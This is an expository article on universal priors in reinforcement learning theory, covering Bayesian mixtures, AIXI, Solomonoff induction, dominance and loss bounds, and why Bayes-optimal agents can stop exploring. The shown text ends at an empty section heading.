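# Universal priors in reinforcement learning theory: what "universal" means for a mixture over environments

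## Agents, environments and priors

In reinforcement learning theory, a universal prior is an initial assignment of weights to possible worlds, meant to serve an agent in whichever of those worlds it ends up. Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error. The agent acts, receives observations and numerical rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as it can in surroundings it does not know at the start. A Bayesian agent revises its probabilities as evidence comes in, so it must start with some probabilities, and these cannot come from experience. This raises the question of what prior would suit an agent that could find itself in any world.

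Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior for sequence prediction in the 1960s, and it has held up very well. The choice of prior is much less settled for agents whose actions change what happens next, partly because "universal" has no single obvious meaning in that setting.

### The interaction loop

In the standard model, the agent takes an action at each time step and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and outgoing data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor might supply the reward.

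A policy and an environment together generate the history. The policy gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each possible action, given the history so far. The environment gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the agent's latest action. Much of the practical literature assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The general theory drops this assumption, so the agent's first action can still determine its reward on step one million.

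The model also assumes that the sets of actions and percepts are finite and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The limit on rewards is a mild restriction, since rescaling bounded rewards does not change which policies are best. The model places the agent outside its environment, so that the two affect each other only through actions and percepts. This describes a chess program accurately, but a robot less accurately, because the robot's computer is itself part of the world.

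The sum of an endless stream of rewards can be infinite, so the theory gives each step a discount weight and requires the weights to have a finite sum. The most common choice is geometric discounting, where step t has weight γ^t, with γ a constant below 1. The agent's effective horizon is the number of steps ahead that hold all but a small fraction ε of the remaining weight. With ε at 1%, the horizon is 459 steps for γ = 0.99 and 4,603 steps for γ = 0.999, and it does not change as the agent ages. If the weights are 1/t² instead, the horizon at step t is about 99t steps, so it lengthens as the agent ages. Under geometric discounting, the horizon grows only as γ approaches 1.

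The value of policy π in environment ν, written V(π, ν), is the expected discounted sum of rewards divided by the sum of the discount weights. The division keeps values between 0 and 1, and a policy that receives reward 1 at every step has value 1 whatever γ is. Vmax(ν) is the supremum of V(π, ν) over all policies π. Under the assumptions above, some policy attains it.

### Two buttons

Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, A or B, at the first step. In environment X, pressing A gives reward 1 forever and pressing B gives reward 0 forever. In environment Y, the rewards are swapped. Only the first press counts, and the agent cannot check beforehand which environment it is in.

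Each environment is trivial for an agent that knows which one it is in, so Vmax(X) = Vmax(Y) = 1. The policy of pressing A has value 1 in X and 0 in Y.

### Priors, mixtures and posteriors

Before any observation, a prior w assigns a weight w(ν) to every environment ν in some countable class, with the weights adding up to 1. The environments in the class are the agent's hypotheses. Most of the theory assumes that the true environment is among them, in which case the learning problem is called realizable.

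Averaging the hypotheses with the prior's weights produces a single new environment, the mixture ξ:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions)

The average runs over whole sequences of percepts. This is the same as drawing one hypothesis at the start, with probabilities given by w, and keeping it. With weight 1/2 each on X and Y, the mixture gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 after the first press, whichever button the agent chose. If the first reward was 1, every later reward is certain to be 1, because the hypothesis is not redrawn at each step.

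As the history h grows, the weights shift by Bayes' rule. The posterior weight of a hypothesis is its prior weight times the probability it gave to the percepts in h, divided by the probability the mixture gave to them:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

Suppose the agent presses A and receives reward 1. Environment X gave that percept probability 1, and the mixture gave it probability 1/2, so the posterior weight of X is (1/2 × 1) / (1/2) = 1. If the reward is 0, Y gets posterior weight 1 by the same arithmetic. Either way, the agent knows which environment it is in after one press, but in the second case it can't use that knowledge to get more reward.

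The fact that makes mixtures so convenient is that value is linear in the environment. For every policy π,

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

The proof starts from the probability of a particular history under a fixed policy π. This is the probability that π picks the actions in that history, multiplied by the probability that the environment yields its percepts given those actions. The first factor is the same in every environment, because a policy depends only on the history. The second factor, in the mixture, is by definition the weighted average of its values in the hypotheses. The probability of the history in the mixture is therefore also the weighted average of its probabilities in the hypotheses. Expected reward over the first m steps is a sum, over histories, of probability times discounted reward, so it averages in the same way. Letting m grow gives the result, since discounting makes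 the remainder vanish. Leike shows that the same identity holds partway through the agent's life, with posterior weights in place of prior ones.

In the buttons example, pressing A has value 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2 in the mixture, and so does pressing B. Randomising does not help, because an agent that presses A with probability p has value p in X and 1 − p in Y, and the average is 1/2 for every p.

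A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value in the mixture. In the button problem, every policy is Bayes-optimal if X and Y have equal weights. If X has weight 0.9 and Y has weight 0.1, only pressing A is Bayes-optimal, and its value is 0.9. A Bayes-optimal agent that makes its whole plan at the start has no reason to revise it later, because the plan already maximises value under the posterior given the history the agent has observed.

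*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) uses conditions on which bets an agent accepts to derive the rule that it should rank its policies by a weighted average. If the agent accepts two bets, it must also accept their sum and any positive multiple of either. It must accept a bet that cannot lose and must not refuse one that is sure to win. Its verdict on a bet must also be consistent with its verdict on the same bet with the sides swapped. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it had put weights on the hypotheses and maximised the weighted sum. The argument supports having a prior but doesn't help in choosing one, because it leaves the weights unspecified.

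### Regret

Value in the mixture measures how well an agent does by its own lights. Regret compares it with an agent that knew the truth:

Regret(π, ν) = Vmax(ν) − V(π, ν)

Bayesian regret is the average of this quantity over the hypotheses, with the prior's weights. By linearity it takes a simple form:

Bayesian regret of π = Σ w(ν) · Vmax(ν) − V(π, ξ)

The sum on the right does not depend on the policy, so a Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises value in the mixture, also minimises Bayesian regret.

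Even the lowest possible Bayesian regret can be large. In the button problem, the prior-weighted sum of the optimal values is 1 and the value in the mixture is 1/2 whatever the agent does, so Bayesian regret is always 1/2. Pressing A has regret 0 in X and regret 1 in Y. A longer horizon changes none of these numbers.

In a gentler version, the agent presses a button at every step and each press earns its own reward. The agent can press A once and switch to B for good if it gets nothing. Its regret in X is 0. In Y it loses only the first step's reward, which is a share 1 − γ of the total, or 0.01 for γ = 0.99 and 0.001 for γ = 0.999. Bayesian regret is half of that, and it goes to zero as the horizon grows. The original version differs because its wrong button is a trap, an action that irrevocably loses a substantial part of the attainable long-term value.

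Some papers define regret without discounting, as the best policy's total reward over m steps minus the agent's, and require it to grow more slowly than m. Equivalently, the loss in average reward must go to zero as m grows.

### Weights from description length

A prior over X and Y covers two worlds. An agent that could find itself in any world needs a much larger class, and the usual candidate comes from the theory of computation. An environment is computable if some program can calculate the probability of each next percept, to any desired precision, from the history and the action. This requirement rules out very little that anyone has reason to believe in. Leike points out that current quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories, and that no evidence suggests the physical universe is incomputable. For technical reasons, the theory usually works with a somewhat wider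 class, the lower semicomputable environments, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below without necessarily giving a bound on the error. In this class, the probabilities of the next percept may add up to less than one, because a program can run forever without producing further output. Such a probability assignment is called a semimeasure.

Comparing programs requires a language to write them in. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine (UTM) can run every program. For each Turing machine, there is a string of bits that, placed in front of any input, makes the UTM behave exactly as that machine would. There are infinitely many UTMs, and choosing one amounts to choosing a programming language. Each can imitate any other using a translator program of fixed length.

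The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object, such as a string or an environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on the chosen UTM. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity close to a million, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Switching to another UTM changes every K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines. No program computes K in general, because confirming that a description is the shortest requires knowing which of the shorter programs ever finish.

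A prior can then give each environment ν the weight 2^−K(ν). An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. This formalizes Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. It is also consistent with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts, since no weight is ever zero. Kraft's inequality guarantees that the weights sum to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. The sum may be less than 1, but multiplying all the weights by the same constant does not change which policy is best.

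These weights depend on the language, as an example from Sunehag and Hutter shows. A box holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. A binary code that first separates vegetables from fruit might use 0 for the carrot, 10 for the apple and 11 for the orange. If 0 and 1 get equal weight at each step, the carrot has weight 1/2 and the apple and orange have 1/4 each. An alphabet with one equally weighted letter for each object gives each of them 1/3.

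The choice of UTM can also determine which button the agent presses, even though the choice of button is irreversible and the agent has no evidence about the buttons. Suppose that on some UTM the shortest description of X takes 10 bits and that of Y takes 11. After rescaling, X has weight 2/3 and Y has 1/3, so the Bayes-optimal agent presses A and its Bayesian regret is 1/3. On a UTM with the lengths reversed, it presses B.

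### AIXI and the word "universal"

AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent for a universal mixture. In one line:

AIXI = the policy π that maximises V(π, ξ), where ξ = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν over all lower semicomputable environments ν

Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes the same agent, AIXI, in terms of programs. Every program that could be generating the percepts gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, and AIXI discards programs as soon as they contradict the history. It then plans to the end of its lifetime, alternating between picking the best action at each future step and averaging over the percepts that might follow. Hutter presents AIXI as a definition of ideal behaviour more than an algorithm. He calls its actions limit-computable, meaning a program could print a series of guesses that eventually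 settles on the right one. Leike later proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, although agents within any fixed ε of its performance are.

The word "universal" is used in three senses, and an agent can be universal in all three and still choose a wrong action. Leike calls a prior universal if it gives positive weight to every environment in its class, also called full support, so any prior with positive weight on both X and Y is universal for the class of two. Sunehag and Hutter use the word for dominance, a property of the mixture, whose probabilities must be at least a fixed positive fraction of those of any environment in the class. Hutter calls the agent universal because its design lets it interact with any computable environment.

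In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, raised this difficulty in an online comment on her own research agenda. She was considering priors built on the assumption that an agent meets serious dangers only after it has learned enough to avoid them. This assumption concerns the prior as a whole and cannot be checked one environment at a time. She wrote that for such a prior, it becomes unclear what "universal" means.

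## What universality means when the task is prediction

A predictor receives a sequence one symbol at a time and, before each symbol, assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. It takes no actions, so it cannot affect the sequence. In this setting, an environment is a probability measure μ on sequences, where μ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with the finite string x. Ryabko (2020) points out in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* that a predictor is the same kind of object, because its forecasts after every possible history also define a measure. A mixture of environments can therefore serve as a predictor without modification.

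In Laplace's classic example, if the sun has risen on k of the last n days, the probability that it rises tomorrow is (k + 1)/(n + 2), so three sunrises in three days give 4/5. Laplace treated sunrises as independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and his rule is the mixture over all biases with a uniform prior. Sunrises are not independent, and Ryabko uses the example to illustrate that people often choose a model because it is easy to work with. Solomonoff's mixture replaces the family of coins with every computable environment.

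### Full support, dominance and membership

Full support is a property of the prior, and dominance is a property of the mixture. In a countable class, full support implies dominance in one line, because dropping terms from a sum of non-negative numbers cannot increase it:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x)

A mixture can dominate every environment in a class even if its prior lacks full support. Take a class of three environments. One prints only zeros, another prints only ones, and the "one-toss" environment tosses a fair coin once and repeats the result forever. A prior with weight 1/2 on all zeros, 1/2 on all ones and zero on the one-toss environment lacks full support. Its mixture still dominates the whole class, because it is identical to the one-toss environment.

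This mixture also belongs to its own class, a property that the word "universal" sometimes covers. If we delete the one-toss environment from the class, the same prior has full support and the mixture still dominates, but it is no longer a member. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, observes that every countable class has a mixture that dominates it, whereas the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures is distinctive because it also contains such a mixture. He adds that membership is not in itself important for prediction. The important question is whether an algorithm can compute the mixture, at least in some weak sense, and membership in a class defined by computability guarantees that one can.

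### The dominance bound

To measure how good a forecast is, the theory compares it with the true probabilities. The loss at step t is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the two:

d_t = Σ μ(a | history) · ln [ μ(a | history) / ξ(a | history) ]

The sum runs over the possible next symbols a. The loss is zero if the forecast equals the true probabilities and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. If one of two possible symbols has true probability 0.9 and the predictor gives it 0.5, the loss is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

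The main theorem limits the sum of these losses over all time. The first ingredient is the chain rule for relative entropy. The probability of a string of n symbols is the product of the conditional probabilities of its symbols, under μ and under ξ alike. The logarithm of the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) is therefore a sum of n terms, one for each step. When μ generates the data, the expected value of the term for step t, given the history, is d_t. Hence

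expected total loss over n steps = expected value of ln [ μ(x) / ξ(x) ]

The second ingredient is dominance. If ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x) for every string x, the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds 1/w, so

expected total loss over n steps ≤ ln(1/w)

The number of steps does not appear on the right, so the bound holds for the entire infinite sequence.

If the true environment has weight 2^−10, the mixture's total expected loss over all time is at most 10 ln 2, or about 6.9 nats. At most 69 steps can therefore have an expected loss of 0.1 nats or more, but the bound doesn't limit when those steps occur.

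The bound can be exact. Suppose a mixture contains 1,024 environments, each with weight 2^−10, and each prints a different string of ten bits and then zeros forever. The mixture gives probability 1/2 to each of the first ten bits, whatever came before, so it loses 0.693 nats per bit. After the tenth bit, only one environment fits the history, and the loss is zero. The total loss is ln 1,024, or about 6.93 nats, which equals the bound.

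Other guarantees follow from the same inequality. Suppose the sequence is binary and deterministic, and the predictor always guesses the symbol it considers more likely. When it guesses wrong, it had given the actual symbol probability at most 1/2. Each wrong guess therefore adds at least 0.693 nats of log loss, so with a weight of 2^−10 there can be at most ten of them. For random binary sequences, relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference between the true and forecast probabilities, so the expected squared differences add up to at most half the bound, here about 3.5. Solomonoff stated his convergence theorem in this form. Because the sum is finite, the differences converge to zero with probability one.

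Blackwell and Dubins proved that dominance makes the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones for all future events, however distant, and not just for the next symbol. But dominance is a demanding condition, and Ryabko shows that no measure dominates the coins of every possible bias. These coins form an uncountable family, and each almost surely produces sequences whose long-run frequency of heads equals its bias. A measure that dominated every coin would have to give positive probability to each coin's set of such sequences, but these sets don't overlap, so a single measure can do this for only countably many of them.

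Part of the guarantee holds even without realizability. In Ryabko's version of the argument, an arbitrary source generates the data, and the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis with weight w by at most ln(1/w). For a hypothesis with weight 2^−10, the excess is at most about 6.9 nats, even if every hypothesis is false.

### Changing the reference machine

With weights 2^−K(ν), the bound becomes K(μ) ln 2, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine alters every K by at most the length of a compiler between the two machines.

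Suppose a 20-bit compiler lets a machine V run programs written for another machine, U. An environment with a 10-bit description on U then has a description of at most 30 bits on V. The loss bound for that environment rises from 6.9 nats to at most 20.8, an increase of at most 20 ln 2, or about 13.9 nats. The same limit applies to the actual losses, because every weight on V is at least 2^−20 times the corresponding weight on U, so the mixture on V is at least 2^−20 times the mixture on U for every string. Whatever generates the data, the predictor based on V loses at most about 13.9 nats more in total than the one based on U.

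A difference of 13.9 nats is negligible over a million symbols but large over 20 bits, since a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit loses 13.9 nats on any 20-bit string. For sequences this short, the theorem allows the choice of machine to matter as much as the difference between perfect prediction and assigning 1/2 to every bit. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes the same point about errors: if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, fewer than m errors are not guaranteed.

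A small change to the machine can spoil an individual forecast. Suppose U is modified so that the one-bit program 0 describes the sequence of nineteen zeros, a single one, and then zeros forever, while every old program still works if it begins with an extra 1. The new machine is universal, and its compiler for old programs is one bit long. After nineteen zeros, its mixture gives a one more than half the probability, because the special sequence started with weight 1/2 and all the other hypotheses together had at most 1/2. If the sequence is in fact all zeros, the total extra loss is only ln 2, about 0.7 nats, but almost all of it can fall on that one forecast. A predictor loses no more than this, but Leike and Hutter show that an agent that acts has no comparable protection against a bad choice of machine.

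### Why no computable measure dominates every computable measure

The computable measures form a countable class, so mixtures that dominate them all exist, but none of these mixtures is computable. The proof is a diagonal argument, since any computable predictor can be used to construct a computable sequence that it predicts badly.

Let ρ be a computable measure, and suppose that it dominates every computable measure. Then ρ gives positive probability to every finite string, because any string followed by zeros forever is a computable sequence. Build a binary sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, calculate the probability that ρ gives to a zero, given the symbols so far, to within 0.1. If the calculated value is below 1/2, the next symbol is a zero, and otherwise it is a one. Either way, ρ gave the chosen symbol a probability of at most 0.6. (The margin of 0.1 is there because a program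 can approximate a real number without ever being able to establish that it equals exactly 1/2.)

After n symbols, ρ has given the string a probability of at most 0.6^n. The procedure is a program, so the sequence and the measure that gives it probability one are both computable. Dominance would require some constant c > 0 with ρ(x) ≥ c for every initial string x of the sequence. But 0.6^n eventually falls below any such constant, and is below 2^−10 after 14 symbols. So ρ doesn't dominate that measure, and it loses at least 0.51 nats at every step of the sequence.

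Ryabko uses the same construction, without the restriction to computable predictors, to show that no predictor works for every sequence. If ρ is a computable measure, the sequence on which it fails is also computable. The argument also has time-bounded versions, in which the diagonal sequence takes somewhat longer to compute than the forecasts.

### How semimeasures escape the diagonal

Theorists use the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures because it contains a universal mixture of its own members. A semimeasure ν satisfies ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1) for every binary string x, and a measure satisfies this with equality. For instance, a program that reads random bits might print 0 first with probability 1/2, print 1 first with probability 1/4, and run forever without printing anything with probability 1/4. The probabilities of the two first symbols then sum to only 3/4.

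Leonid Levin showed that a program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, with repetitions. It takes every program that produces a stream of rising lower bounds and filters the output. If the bounds for x0 and x1 add up to more than the bound for x, the filter raises the bound for x to match. It ignores any new bound that would push the total above one. The filtered stream always describes a semimeasure, and if the original stream already described one, filtering doesn't change its limiting values. With this list, an algorithm can approximate the mixture from below by adding more semimeasures and improving the bounds for each. The mixture is therefore lower semicomputable and belongs to the class it mixes over. No such list exists for the computable measures. If one did, an algorithm could compute their mixture to any precision, which the diagonal argument rules out.

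The diagonal construction fails at its first step against this mixture. It must determine which of the two possible next symbols is less likely, but it has only lower bounds on their probabilities, and those bounds can still rise. A sequence that takes the less likely symbol at every step still exists, and the mixture predicts it badly, but no program can compute it.

The missing probability is unavoidable. A lower semicomputable measure is also computable, because for any string x, lower bounds on the probabilities of all other strings of the same length give an upper bound on the probability of x. If a universal mixture were a measure, it would therefore be a computable measure that dominates every computable measure, and by the diagonal argument, no such measure exists.

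The loss bound holds despite the missing probability. The proof uses only dominance, and missing probability in the forecast can raise the loss at a step but never make it negative. One can also normalise the mixture by rescaling its forecasts at each step so that they add up to one. As *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes, normalising never lowers the probability of a string, so dominance still holds, but the result is no longer lower semicomputable. An algorithm can still produce estimates that converge to the right values, but they may be too high as well as too low along the way.

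Weakening the computability requirement further enlarges the class, but a larger class does not necessarily have a universal element. Hutter compares seven classes of measures and semimeasures. No computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures, but there is a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures. If the class includes every measure whose probabilities are limits of computable guesses, no semimeasure of that kind dominates the class.

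### Random programs and weighted sums

Solomonoff did not start from a weighted sum of environments. He imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine and asking how likely its output is to begin with a given string. The machine is a monotone Turing machine, which reads its input in one direction and cannot erase what it has printed. The resulting prior is

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x

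A 10-bit program contributes 2^−10, the probability that ten fair coin tosses produce it. Counting only minimal programs avoids counting a program and its longer extensions separately. Levin later introduced the weighted sum ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν, taken over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Researchers had long known that M and ξ dominate each other, so they are equivalent up to constant factors. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved that the two constructions produce exactly the same set of priors, if one ignores the value at the empty string.

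Every program for the universal machine consists of a code for a particular machine followed by a program for that machine, so we can group the terms of M by code. A machine with a 5-bit code contributes 1/32 times the probability that it would print x if given random bits. Each machine defines a lower semicomputable semimeasure in this way, and together the machines define all of them. So M is a weighted sum of all the semimeasures in the class, each with positive weight.

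The opposite direction requires a machine for any set of weights that an algorithm can approximate from below. Each weight can be written as a sum of powers of 1/2. For example, 3/8 is 1/4 + 1/8. A standard theorem of coding guarantees codewords of matching lengths, here 2 bits and 3 bits, with no codeword the beginning of another. We can then build a universal machine that reads a codeword and behaves as the machine it stands for. Random input bits select each environment with probability equal to its weight, so Solomonoff's prior on the new machine equals the weighted sum.

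Weights generated by random programs are no less arbitrary than hand-picked ones, because any weights that an algorithm can approximate from below are the weights that random programs produce on some universal machine. An argument for a particular set of weights therefore has to be an argument for a particular kind of machine.

Wood and colleagues also proved that dominance is the broader notion, because a semimeasure can belong to the class and dominate it without being a mixture of everything in it. Given a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates the whole class, one can set the probabilities of 0 and 1 as the first symbol to exactly 1/2 each and halve the probabilities of all longer strings. The new semimeasure is still lower semicomputable and still dominates the class, with constants half as large. No prior with full support can produce it, because such a prior gives positive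 weight to environments that may never print a first symbol, so the mixture's probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than one. The convergence theorem for prediction still applies, since it needs only dominance. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the narrower class of mixtures has any advantage.

### Mixtures for classes of any size

The results so far concern countable classes, where a dominating mixture always exists. Ryabko has spent more than a decade studying the broader question of whether, for any set of environments, however large, a mixture of its members can predict them as well as the best predictor of any kind.

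No measure dominates all the coins, but a mixture over those with rational biases gives forecasts whose average loss per toss goes to zero for every coin, whether its bias is rational or not. The best achievable total loss after n tosses grows like half the logarithm of n, reaching about 3.5 nats after 1,000 tosses, so the loss per toss goes to zero even though the total grows without bound. According to *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009), countable mixtures also achieve vanishing average loss for Markov processes, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of previous ones, and for all stationary processes, whose statistics don't change over time.

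For many such continuous families, Solomonoff's prior M incurs at most a constant extra log loss. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) consider computable statistical models with a continuous range of parameters, under conditions that include a positive lower bound on every outcome's probability. For each model they build a machine that draws a parameter at random, in ever finer detail, while it prints data. The machine's probability for any string of data is within a factor of e^(π²/6), about 5.2, of the model's own averaged probability. Since M dominates the machine, M's total log loss exceeds the model's by at most a constant, regardless of the amount of data.

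Ryabko's general theorem requires no structure in the class of measures. Its sharpest form is in Ryabko (2018), *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*. For any set C of measures and any predictor ρ, there is a countable mixture of members of C whose expected total loss exceeds that of ρ by at most 8 log n plus a term of order log log n, on every member of C and after every number of steps n. Logarithms are base 2, so loss is in bits. Ignoring the smaller term, the bound is about 80 bits after 1,000 steps and 160 bits after a million, or 0.08 and 0.00016 bits per step.

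An earlier paper, *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016), considers each predictor's worst long-run average loss over the members of C. It shows that some countable mixture of members of C attains the lowest value any predictor can reach, even when that value is above zero and no predictor can learn to predict the whole class perfectly. For example, consider all binary sequences in which the long-run frequency of ones is 1/3. The best possible worst-case loss is about 0.92 bits per symbol, which a coin with bias 1/3 achieves. A countable mixture of individual sequences from the class also achieves it, although each sequence is deterministic and the class is uncountable. The mixture cannot include every sequence, but for each sequence in the class and each length n, it includes one that agrees with that sequence on the first n symbols.

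The theorems establish that a good prior exists, but they don't give a general method for finding it. Many priors are bad. Diaconis and Freedman found Bayesian predictors that fail to converge on large parts of their own class. The excess of 8 log n also can't always shrink to a constant. Ryabko's counterexample is the class of binary sequences that contain only zeros from some point on. A fair-coin predictor loses one bit per step on each of them. But any mixture over the class must put most of its weight on sequences that become all zeros early. Some sequences with a one at a late position therefore get less probability from the mixture than from the fair coin, and at that position the mixture has lost more than the coin. This excess grows without limit as the position gets later, though possibly very slowly. On any one sequence, the mixture still ends up with the lower total loss, because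 its loss stops growing and the coin's doesn't.

These results assume that the data come from a member of C. They can fail if the data can come from anywhere and the goal is to do nearly as well as the best member of C. Ryabko describes a set C for which some predictor matches the long-run average loss of the best member on all data, but every Bayesian mixture over C does worse by at least a fixed amount per step on some data. Any such set must be uncountable, because the ln(1/w) bound applies to arbitrary data when the set is countable. Ryabko concludes that a modeller should prefer a class large enough to include the truth, even if no predictor does well on that class. A larger class is therefore safer for prediction, although it increases the loss by an amount that the theorems limit.

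### One mixture, many decompositions

After a history x, the mixture's forecast for the next symbol a is an average of the hypotheses' forecasts, with posterior weights:

ξ(a | x) = Σ w(ν | x) · ν(a | x)

The posterior weight of ν is w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x), and ν(x) · ν(a | x) is simply ν(xa), the probability of x followed by a. The sum therefore collapses to

ξ(a | x) = ξ(xa) / ξ(x)

The right-hand side contains no weights or hypotheses, so two priors over entirely different hypotheses give the same forecasts after every history if their mixtures are the same.

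Laplace's rule has two decompositions of this kind. In Laplace's own, a coin has an unknown bias, every bias is equally likely, and the predictor gradually learns which coin it faces. In the other, an urn starts with one ball marked 0 and one marked 1. At each step someone draws a ball at random, notes the mark, and returns it with a new ball of the same mark. After n draws with k ones, k + 1 of the n + 2 balls are marked 1, so the next draw gives a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's formula, but a single hypothesis has weight one, so the predictor has nothing to learn about which environment is the true one.

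Ryabko therefore distinguishes a prior over measures from its barycentre, the single measure obtained by averaging. The two decompositions lead to different statements about loss. If the urn generates the data, the expected loss is zero, and if a coin generates them, it grows like half the logarithm of n. Both statements hold for the same predictor, whichever decomposition its designer had in mind, because the loss depends on the source of the data and the forecasts, and the forecasts depend only on the mixture.

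## Why dominance does not secure good action

The universal mixture carries over to environments that respond to actions with little change, and it still dominates every environment μ in its class:

ξ(percepts | actions) ≥ w(μ) · μ(percepts | actions)

Dominance holds for every sequence of actions, including sequences the agent never chooses. But the agent only gets data about the actions it chooses, so dominance does not guarantee that it will act well.

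### What the agent learns about its own policy

When the agent follows a policy π in the true environment μ, the probability that π picks the actions in a history is the same under μ and under ξ. It therefore cancels in the ratio of the history's probability under μ to its probability under ξ, and this ratio still never exceeds 1/w(μ). The bound on total log loss therefore applies to the agent's forecasts of its own percepts.

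The agent also learns how much reward to expect. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins applies to the histories that π generates, so the mixture's probabilities for the entire future under π converge to the true ones. Value is an expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so it converges too. Writing V(π, ν | h) for the value of continuing with π after history h,

V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0 with probability one, as h grows

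Hutter proved on-policy convergence for AIXI. As Leike and Hutter point out, this guarantees nothing about parts of the environment that the agent doesn't explore, even if they are more rewarding.

Suppose an agent presses A or B at every step, and A always gives a reward of 1/2. In environment G, B always gives a reward of 1. In environment H, the first press of B ends all reward forever. The prior gives G weight 0.4 and H weight 0.6. Pressing A forever has value 0.5, and switching to B has value 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. Pressing A for a while before switching doesn't help, because A gives the same reward in both environments and so leaves the weights unchanged. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore never presses B. It predicts every reward perfectly, with zero total log loss, but if it is in G, it gets only half the reward it could have had.

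A predictor can't get stuck in this way. If two hypotheses disagree about the next symbol, at least one loses weight when the symbol arrives. But G and H disagree only about what would happen if the agent pressed B, so no amount of experience with A favors one over the other.

### An agent that stops exploring

The agent in this example avoids B because B might be a trap. Bayes-optimal agents can leave an action untested even when trying it would do no lasting harm.

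Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards for learning to act well. Both use the gap, at each step, between the best value attainable from the current history and the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far goes to zero in every environment of the class, which allows the agent to explore forever as long as it does so less and less often.

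Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in the class of all computable stochastic environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, and his result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key step in his proof was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They call this somewhat surprising, because researchers usually assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration against exploitation in a principled way.

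A small class of environments shows how this can happen. In environment μ, the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and "down" gives 0. For each T = 1, 2, 3, ..., environment ν_T is the same as μ except that "down" gives a reward of 1 from step T onwards. Let μ have weight 1/2, ν_1 weight 1/4, ν_2 weight 1/8, and so on. The agent is in μ and discounts rewards with γ = 0.99.

Each time the agent tries "down" and gets nothing, it eliminates every ν_T whose change should already have happened. After a failed test at step 7, only ν_8, ν_9 and later ones remain. Their weights add up to 1/256, which is 1/128 of the weight of μ. If μ is true, another test loses 1/2 for one step, or 0.005 in value. If one of the remaining ν_T is true, the test can gain at most 1/2, which is about 0.004 when multiplied by the relative weight of 1/128. The weighted gain is therefore smaller than the loss,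 at this step and at every later one, so the agent plays "up" forever. The same holds after a failed test at any step beyond the seventh, so the agent makes at most seven tests.

In ν_T, where T is later than the agent's last test, the agent receives the same percepts as in μ, so it takes the same actions. From step T onwards it earns 1/2 per step when it could earn 1. This gap never closes, so the agent fails both standards even though its prior gave ν_T positive weight. None of these environments contains a trap. The agent fails because the weights of an infinite class must have a finite sum, so the weight left on untested possibilities shrinks towards zero while the loss from a test stays the same.

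A Bayes-optimal policy can do better if the agent becomes more patient. Leike and Hutter cite an exception among Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. If the agent can always return to every state and its effective horizon grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal policy achieves even strong asymptotic optimality.

It is debatable how serious a fault Orseau found. His *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) concludes that AIXI's behaviour can be suboptimal and still be the most rational available. The agent in the example declined a bet that was bad by its own estimate. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that the standards are also lenient toward an agent that walks into a trap, which counts as optimal from then on because no other policy would do better from there. Some agents that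 explore more than a Bayes-optimal agent are asymptotically optimal, including one based on Thompson sampling that Leike analysed. But exploring everything is dangerous in a world with traps, so a Bayesian can reasonably reply that the agent should explore exactly as much as is optimal under its prior, in which case how well it acts depends on the prior.

### The indifference prior

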